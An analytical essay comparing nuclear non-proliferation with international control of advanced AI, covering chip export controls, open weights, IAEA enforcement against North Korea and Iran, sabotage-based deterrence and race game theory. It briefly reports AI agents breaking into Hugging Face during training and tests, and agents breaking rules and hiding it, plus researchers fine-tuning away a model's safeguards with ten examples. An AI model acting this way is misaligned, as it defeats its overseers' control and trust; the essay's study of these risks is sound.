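The critique makes nuclear materials sound easier to withhold than they were. They are scarce because the plants that make them are hard to build, but Pakistan and North Korea built them. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason, and extreme ultraviolet lithography has far fewer suppliers than centrifuge parts ever had. The critique also says that any nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. If so, leaks matter less for AI, because 5,000 smuggled chips would only slightly increase a country's computing power, while 25 kg of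 highly enriched uranium may give it a bomb.

China's own chip production supports both sides. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. It may miss that target, and each of these chips is somewhat less powerful than an H200, but the growth suggests the critics are right to call the American advantage temporary. Beijing also seems confident enough to turn foreign chips away, in which case withholding them gives Washington little leverage. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China had largely refused H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

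But Chinese developers still seem to want the best American chips. They rent large numbers of them abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, the controls have serious gaps, but Chinese chips also aren't yet good enough for these companies.

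The short lag between Chinese and American models is harder for defenders of the chip controls to explain. Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. It put the average lag of the best open-weight models from any country at only about three months. Three years of chip controls had therefore not kept anyone far behind. Defenders can answer that China might have caught up completely without the controls, and that test scores measure only part of their effect, because chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run as well as how good the model is. The number of copies would matter a great deal if companies automate AI research with thousands of agents.

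On this evidence, suppliers can make it slower and more expensive for a rival to develop advanced AI, but they can't prevent it. Rented computing makes up a quarter of China's total. If the November rule ended all of it and the rest doubled every year, China could replace the loss in about five months. AI Frontiers accepts that controls gain time and says the policy question is how to use it. The United States currently uses that time to stay ahead, which might allow American developers to be careful, but the controls don't require them to be.

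### Models that anyone can copy

Open weights have no equivalent in the nuclear regime. Khan's centrifuge drawings were also easy to copy, but his customers still had to build thousands of machines and run them for months, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A server with eight H200 chips has just enough memory to hold it. The developer can't recall a published model, even if it later releases a safer version.

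In addition to its controls on chips, the United States briefly controlled some model weights. A January 2025 rule covered the private weights of certain advanced models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It did not cover open weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. They could stop American companies from using these models, but they could not delete copies elsewhere.

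Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can reduce safety. He expects people to turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers, which would let authorities see less of what they do with AI. He cites the smuggling that followed the chip controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. He adds that closed models can be tampered with too. Researchers broke the safeguards of an open model and of one that OpenAI offered through its own service by training them further. Ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough for the OpenAI model.

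His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make things worse overall. To show that, he would need to compare how much use became hidden with how much stopped. Office workers' use of forbidden chatbots is also weak evidence of how a group that wants to build a weapon would behave. The provider of a closed model can notice an attack, fix the weakness and cut off the attacker, who is left without a copy of the model. But restrictions would also take open models away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

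Gomes would let model weights circulate and put the safeguards into the chips that run them. This could work for large new data centres, but it would take years to replace the chips people already own, and many smaller models run on ordinary computers.

A leading company would probably keep the weights of its most capable model private, so open weights matter less for the first loss of control than for what happens next. If open models stayed a few months behind, a moratorium after the first serious warning might begin only shortly before someone published a similar model. Governments would have to require testing before publication, and China would have to agree, because its companies publish many of the strongest open models. China might find this harder to accept than a limit on chips, since its ambassador has urged the Security Council to promote open-source AI.

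## Responses to violations of an agreement

If inspectors discovered a forbidden training run, someone would still need to stop it. In the nuclear regime, this is the Security Council's job. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years after its secret plants were exposed, and on North Korea about fourteen years after the first discrepancies were found. An AI developer might finish a dangerous model in months, so a response that slow could come too late.

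### From a finding to a penalty

The IAEA can withdraw its technical help from a country and suspend its membership privileges, but it can't impose sanctions. An inspector who finds a discrepancy reports it to the director general, who asks the government to explain. If the answers don't satisfy him, he tells the Board of Governors, which decides by a simple majority of those voting whether the country has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the Security Council. If the Council imposes sanctions, each country has to apply them through its own laws, as Wasil and colleagues point out, so a neighbour that ignores smuggling can weaken them.

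| Step | Who decides | Who can block it | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | IAEA inspectors | The inspected government, by refusing access | 1992 | 2003 |
| First referral | Board of Governors | Half of those voting | April 1993 | February 2006 |
| First sanctions | Security Council | Any permanent member, or seven members who withhold their votes | October 2006 | December 2006 |
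| Negotiated limits | The governments involved | Any of them | October 1994 | July 2015 |

Governments can negotiate at any stage. They can also use force without the UN Security Council's approval, as Israel and the United States did against Iran, but that is outside the non-proliferation regime's procedure.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium in several different years, so it might have had kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA Board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed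 no sanctions.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants. In return, it would get two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years, but construction of the new reactors fell far behind schedule.

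In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 of the 90 days' notice in 1993. The Board referred the case again in February, but the Council took no action, partly because China objected. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

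The 1994 agreement probably kept North Korea from separating more plutonium for eight years, which is more than the UN Security Council achieved, though critics say it rewarded the country for cheating. Sanctions that begin after a test can punish a country and slow its next steps, but they are too late to prevent the first bomb.

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. Britain, France and Germany opened talks with Iran the next year, so the IAEA Board of Governors delayed action. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council the following February. Several rounds of sanctions followed before Iran accepted limits in July 2015. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and it had to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials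 estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

The agreement also included a rule, known as snapback, that prevented permanent members from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If one of the agreement's parties complained to the Council, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

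The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level. The amount of uranium-235 in it was

440.9 kg × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg,

or more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, and blamed the agency for failing to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned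 in September, though Russia and China do not accept that they are in force.

A second war began in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. On 9 September the Board finally referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* described concrete action as unlikely because both can veto it.

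Late in 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. It has never inspected the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors don't know exactly where the plant is. The United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only after attacks and threats end. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (Times of Israel, 2026) reports no breakthrough in the talks by 1 December.

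The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and Iran has not tested a weapon. But inspectors have lost track of Iran's declared enriched uranium, whose amount and location they knew before the bombing. Outsiders have little evidence to tell whether the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb by years or persuaded Iran's leaders to build one in secret.

### Libya gives up its programme

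Libya's case was at first more encouraging. Libya approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, while it was still buying centrifuge parts from the Khan network, and announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The next month, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of Libyan equipment and documents to Tennessee. The Board found that Libya had broken its obligations but reported this to the Council only for information, and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

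Libya faced years of sanctions, the interception of Khan's shipment and the example of the invasion of Iraq. It had also been credibly offered better relations, and its enrichment programme wasn't working. Historians disagree about which of these factors mattered most. South Africa dismantled its bombs without comparable military pressure, as its war in Angola ended and its government prepared to give up apartheid.

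In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had agreed to disarm. That spring, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade. Gaddafi's overthrow and the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement give a government good reason to doubt that complying will keep it safe. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a country that stopped developing AI had to trust its rival not to use the resulting lead against it.

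### How long a response to an AI violation could take

The Board made its referral in September 2026, 454 days after its finding in June 2025. In that time a developer could complete four consecutive 100-day training runs. If inspectors noticed such a run on its thirtieth day, governments would have 70 days to stop it.

These figures measure the time it takes to finish a model, but nobody knows which model would be dangerous. The IAEA can estimate how long it takes to turn plutonium into bomb parts because engineers know the steps. No one has built a superintelligence, so no one knows the steps or how long they would take. A developer might need many more training runs, or new methods that take decades to find. It might also have a dangerous system before training ends, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and tests.

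Fully automated AI research would shorten the warning further, but the amount is disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it might lead to superintelligence too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections give months to years. An agreement would have to assume the shorter estimate, because governments could not correct a late response. It would therefore need a rule that a suspect run stops first and any dispute about it is settled afterwards. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, idling 29,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $42 million, which a leading company could afford even if the suspicion proved wrong.

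### Penalties in an AI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes cutting off new supplies of AI chips to countries that don't join. This would be a serious penalty for a country that imports them, but it wouldn't stop a training run on chips the country already had, and it would hurt China less each year as Chinese production grew.

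This penalty would take effect much faster if chips needed regular permission to keep working. The permission could lapse within days, and the chips would shut down wherever they were. But most chips already in use lack a secure version of this feature.

Trade sanctions are slower, and North Korea built its nuclear arsenal despite them. They would also be much harder to use against the countries most likely to build superintelligence. The United States and China could each retaliate against the other's economy, and each could veto UN sanctions against itself.

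The breakdown of New START is probably a better guide to a dispute between equals. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation in February. In June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but inspectors could no longer check. The United States responded mainly by withholding the same cooperation that Russia had withheld. Under an AI halt, the equivalent response would be for each side to resume training once it believed the other had.

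A snapback rule would help prevent an accused country from vetoing penalties against itself. Under an AI treaty, chip supplies could stop automatically after a complaint unless the treaty's council voted to continue them. But a government could then file a false complaint to slow a competitor, so the treaty would need a quick technical review of complaints and probably a penalty for those made in bad faith.

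The draft superintelligence treaty goes beyond economic penalties. Its members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in countries outside it. The treaty includes a dispute process that is meant to minimise what it calls "Protective Actions". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote more bluntly in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat might be credible against a small country, but against a nuclear power it would risk the kind of catastrophe that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

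### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (founder of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) doubt that governments would wait for a council to vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it doesn't. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return.

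Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that it looks like a technical fault.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default and want governments to make it safer. Rivals would tell each other what would provoke each level of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They might eventually install jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give governments time to reach an agreement rather than last for decades.

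The comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down over retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model in which a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 if the strike works 90 per cent of the time, but 910 if it works 10 per cent of the time. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines to keep *π* low, so waiting is fairly safe. In the model's AI race, a country that waits has no second strike to threaten. It loses nearly everything if its rival succeeds, and is ruined along with its rival if the rival loses control.

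Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that MAIM relies on stopping a project beforehand, so it needs no retaliation. That answers the objection about structure, but it makes MAIM depend on sabotage succeeding.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop an AI project, because developers can return to the last good saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 per cent of a developer's chips, a 100-day run would take about 112 days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage needn't stop a project permanently to be useful, because it raises costs and forces a rival to spend money on protection. This is reasonable, but a government that expects to dominate the world may accept a long delay.

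The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully automated AI research as the equivalent. MIRI objects that companies automate research bit by bit, so no single step would justify an attack, and that a rival who waited for full automation would have almost no time left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, while a rival government might not notice that a company's agents had taken over the last research tasks from its staff.

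Better monitoring would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja say that spying can provide the first information, because security at most AI companies is lax. They are probably right about large projects, but if companies improve their security, rivals will see less and have fewer ways to intervene quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

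Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge that MAIM invites war by arguing that a race to superintelligence would do so anyway, and that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. Their first point is fair, but a published doctrine can also make sabotage seem normal, and a government that misreads a rival's progress might attack a harmless project. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Since they made that comparison in September 2025, the United States has gone to war with Iran again, and inspectors have still not found out what happened to Iran's uranium. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres could end far worse.

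MIRI would deter an earlier step, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders can see these steps more easily, and there would be more time to respond. But governments would have to give up many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones.

### Companies within reach of the law

Most of these difficulties arise because no one has authority over a powerful state, but a government does have authority over a company on its territory. A court can order a training run to stop, and police can enter the building and cut the power. This could happen within days, without a vote by the IAEA board or the UN Security Council. The law can also punish individuals, as Sanders's bill would with prison terms.

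Smugglers are also easier to punish than governments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fines, criminal charges and a ban on future chip shipments for anyone caught with diverted chips. Such a ban would hurt a data-centre company far more than it would hurt China.

However, a company's home government has to be willing to punish it. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Many Pakistanis regarded Khan as a national hero. The American and Chinese governments might be as reluctant to punish their leading AI companies, particularly if their armed forces used the companies' models.

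A treaty could make each government answerable for the companies on its territory. Inspectors would first report a forbidden training run to the home government, which would have perhaps three days to halt it. Other countries would treat the violation as the state's own only if that government refused or missed the deadline. Domestic courts would then handle most accidents and ordinary cheating. The slower international process would still be needed for secret government projects and for companies that their governments had decided to protect.

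## Differences in who builds the technology, who is endangered and what restraint costs

Companies build most AI, and they answer to their governments. This is one of five differences from nuclear weapons that affect whether countries could agree on limits, and most of them make agreement harder. But an AI that nobody can control would also endanger the country that built it, and if governments believed this, they might find restraint easier to accept than nuclear disarmament.

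### Companies build AI, but states built the bomb

DuPont and other companies built much of the Manhattan Project's industrial plant, but the US government paid for it and decided what to use it for. In AI, private companies and commercial uses drive the research, as participants pointed out at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026).

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, writes that the American military often developed technologies during the Cold War that civilians later adopted, whereas it now relies heavily on civilian innovation. Strict safety rules might therefore slow the companies whose work the armed forces want. The physicists who lobbied Congress in 1945 had no financial stake in the bomb, and McNamara notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government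 programmes were.

Private development of frontier AI makes an agreement harder to reach, because companies with a great deal to lose can lobby against it. But it probably makes an agreement easier to keep. A government gives up less of its own power by restraining companies than by destroying its weapons, and it can restrain them through ordinary law. One study in Hatz's review draws on nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator pay for accidents up to a limit and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Such a rule makes sense for companies but not for armed forces. The advantage of dealing with companies would shrink if governments took over frontier AI, as supporters of a new Manhattan Project want.

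### Proof of the danger

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) say that deep fear of nuclear war was a key reason for founding the IAEA and agreeing the NPT. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do. For AI, they found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk. They wrote this in June 2023, and the incidents of 2026 have since shown that AI agents can break rules and hide it. But experts still disagree enormously about the risk of extinction, so a government that doesn't want an agreement can easily find someone who says none is needed.

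Hiroshima may have helped efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons less than people assume. It showed that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that a war could end humanity, and scientists did not publish the theory of nuclear winter until the 1980s. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed they couldn't stop it.

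The bombing of Hiroshima also proved that the weapon worked, and Stalin ordered his crash programme the same month. From a serious loss of control over AI, other governments would learn of a danger but not of a weapon they could use, so it might lead to an agreement faster than Hiroshima did, provided that people survived it and agreed on the cause. They might not agree on the cause, since some critics blamed the company rather than the technology after the Hugging Face attack.

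### The cost of giving up a general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in their AI Frontiers critique of the nuclear comparison that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country that gave up all nuclear technology would lose some electricity and medical treatments, but almost every industry would lose something if it gave up AI.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why civilian uses can make arms control difficult. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply built into the armed forces and the economy.

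Biotechnology is hard to inspect. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons that an inspection could expose. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspectorate, although disputes over export controls and biodefence research also contributed.

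AI in general has the same problem. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think superintelligence could be an exception. They expect that building it would require enormous data centres, which outsiders could distinguish from those used for most civilian AI. Also, no economy depends on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet. They would therefore limit a treaty to the most advanced general-purpose systems and deal with military drones or hacking tools separately.

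Such a treaty would cost much less than a ban on AI, since hospitals and banks could keep the models they have. But Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the forbidden projects harder to distinguish. Companies also use the same data centres to develop their next commercial models, and would lose the expected sales. This cost will probably rise as more businesses depend on the newest models, which is a reason to negotiate early.

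### A technology that improves by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn contrast the bomb, which a country either has or lacks, with AI, which becomes more useful by degrees. This difference also affects where a treaty can draw a line. The nuclear line is not perfectly sharp, since Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent without building a weapon, but the NPT could at least use a nuclear explosion as a test. An AI treaty has to pick a point on a scale, and a developer just below that point will have nearly the same capability as one just above it.

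Rivals may also fail to notice when someone is close to a dangerous level of AI capability. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the surprise at cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

When AI improves gradually, a small violation usually brings a small reward, so an agreement could survive some cheating. This stops being true if small gains add up, or if one of them leads to superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

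Risk can also build up while each step looks worthwhile. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development earns 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival is safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival is unsafe, so it always looks better at the time. Over a whole race, two players who are always unsafe would expect 68 points each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe. But the unsafe players also have a probability *p* of losing everything. They do worse than the safe ones if

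68(1 − *p*) < 59,

or if *p* is above about 13 per cent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. To act on this, governments would have to judge the whole race, while companies and officials usually decide about the next model.

### A danger to its own maker

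A nuclear weapon is meant to threaten its owner's enemies, and it endangers the owner mainly through accidents or retaliation. The closest nuclear parallel to an uncontrolled AI came before the first test in 1945, when physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recall that one of them, Arthur Compton, thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The test went ahead after his colleagues calculated that the atmosphere would not burn, but nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

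A game between two states shows how much this difference could matter. All the numbers are invented, in the same proportions as in the earlier calculation for a halt, but here each state has to guess what the other will do. Each state either races to build superintelligence or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both states 100. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a state that raced alone gains 10 and the one that held back loses 10, while two states that both raced finish level and get 0. The expected results are:

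- Racing alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- Both racing: −100*p*
- Holding back while the rival races: −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, which means *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
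| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 40% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 10% |

At 5 per cent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −5 instead of 0. At 20 per cent, neither state gains by breaking mutual restraint, because racing alone brings −12. But if its rival is already racing and *p* stays the same, a state that joins in improves its payoff from −28 to −20 because it avoids the loss of falling behind. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

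The last column of the table follows from a simple comparison. Whatever the rival does, racing improves a state's expected result by 10(1 − *p*) if the risk of catastrophe is left aside. Holding back avoids the expected loss of 100*p*, but only if the rival holds back too. A state should therefore hold back if its confidence in the rival is greater than

(1 − *p*) ÷ 10*p*.

#### Shared beliefs and assurance

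Two governments can end up racing even if one of them takes the risk seriously. Suppose American leaders put *p* at 5 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 20 per cent. The United States will race whatever China does. If Chinese leaders know this, they will race too, even though they expect a one in five chance of catastrophe.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore want any coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that the other side knows it. In their model, the first country to build general AI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and hasty development costs both countries *c*. A cautious country facing a hasty one has a chance *x* of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

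(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, if *x* is 0.2 and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, haste brings an expected gain of 3. Mutual caution is then stable if the shared loss is greater than 3.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. The table supports them, since a state that puts *p* at 20 per cent needs only 40 per cent confidence in its rival. But this depends on treating extinction as ten times worse than falling behind. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that considers the two equally bad. It sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back, so it builds its own. If falling behind is a loss of 100 in the game above, the confidence needed at a *p* of 20 per cent rises from 40 to about 87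 per cent, so leaders who would rather risk everyone's death than accept defeat would need very good inspections.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, much more pessimistically, that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing, because a catastrophe hurts every player equally and the harm therefore cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting. In the two-state game, the harm does cancel out if the rival will race anyway, because −100*p* then appears in both results, but not if holding back would prevent the race. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rivals can convince each other that they will hold back.

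#### When a second racer adds to the risk

Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the result also depends on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. He imagines two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so the other might as well light candles too. AI might be like this if everyone uses the same methods and those methods are either safe or deadly. The second project then adds no risk, as in the table.

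But each project might instead carry a separate risk. If each has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two together have a 36 per cent chance. Joining a racing rival now has an expected payoff of −36, while staying out has one of −28. With separate risks and these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever *p* is above 10 per cent, whatever its rival does. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two cases. He also suggests that racing could become a habit, just as tenants who have always lit small candles may keep lighting candles when the shops sell only large ones.

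#### Unequal rivals

The two states in the game are equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to lead, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. Pausing alone can help in this model because the cautious state may still win, and would then win safely.

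If one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up. In the earlier calculation, the leading country was the most likely to refuse a halt that binds the leaders, because a permanent halt would take away its expected prize. The pause that Roussel and colleagues have in mind is temporary and lets the leader stay ahead. American officials might therefore accept a pause more readily than a ban, and Chinese officials might distrust it for the same reason.

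#### What the game leaves out

The two-state game treats each government as a single person who chooses once. Real governments choose repeatedly and have to win elections or keep the support of a ruling party. Companies may race against their government's wishes. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation in a repeated race is easier when general AI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development earns good returns in the meantime.

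The game also omits sabotage, war and theft of models. It gives mutual restraint a value of 0, although a delay would deprive people of medicines and other benefits. It also assumes a state either holds back completely or not at all. Some of these simplifications favour racing and others favour restraint. The 9 per cent threshold is therefore only an illustration and does not show whether the real risk is high enough for a treaty.

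### What people use the analogy for

Critics often cite differences like these to reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Hatz thinks they overlook much of what researchers use it for. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that used nuclear history to give advice on AI, and followed up their references. She sorted the 43 works she selected into four areas:

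- the early development of a new technology and the first attempts to govern it;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety rules within a country.

Many of these works acknowledge large differences between the technologies. Hatz finds that they still use the analogy in three ways that don't require a close resemblance. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered such ideas before.

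A study by Stafford and colleagues shows that borrowing a concept can help even if AI does not resemble uranium. They combined ideas from the nuclear arms race and the race to patent an invention, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. The 43 works she reviewed therefore probably overrepresent people who find the comparison useful. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it can't show that the analogy improves their advice.

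Afina and Lewis think the nuclear comparison distorts the debate and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Horowitz and Kahn object that it raises false hopes of stopping the spread of AI models and puts too much emphasis on weapons. They say work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. Hatz's three uses don't fully answer this objection, because a useful concept can still take attention from something more urgent. But in their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn mostly discuss governing AI as it exists now and largely set aside superintelligence, which is the main concern of people worried about extinction.

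Röhrlich points out that most nuclear crises were disputes about where peaceful use ends, which weakens one of the critics' main contrasts between nuclear technology and AI. Governments had to negotiate that line, as they did with Iran's 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. So the lack of a natural line for AI doesn't rule out an agreement, although AI negotiators have no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantities to start from.

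She adds that Eisenhower meant "Atoms for Peace" partly to legitimize nuclear development despite its risks and to shape the emerging world order. The head of an AI company who calls for an international agency may have similar motives.

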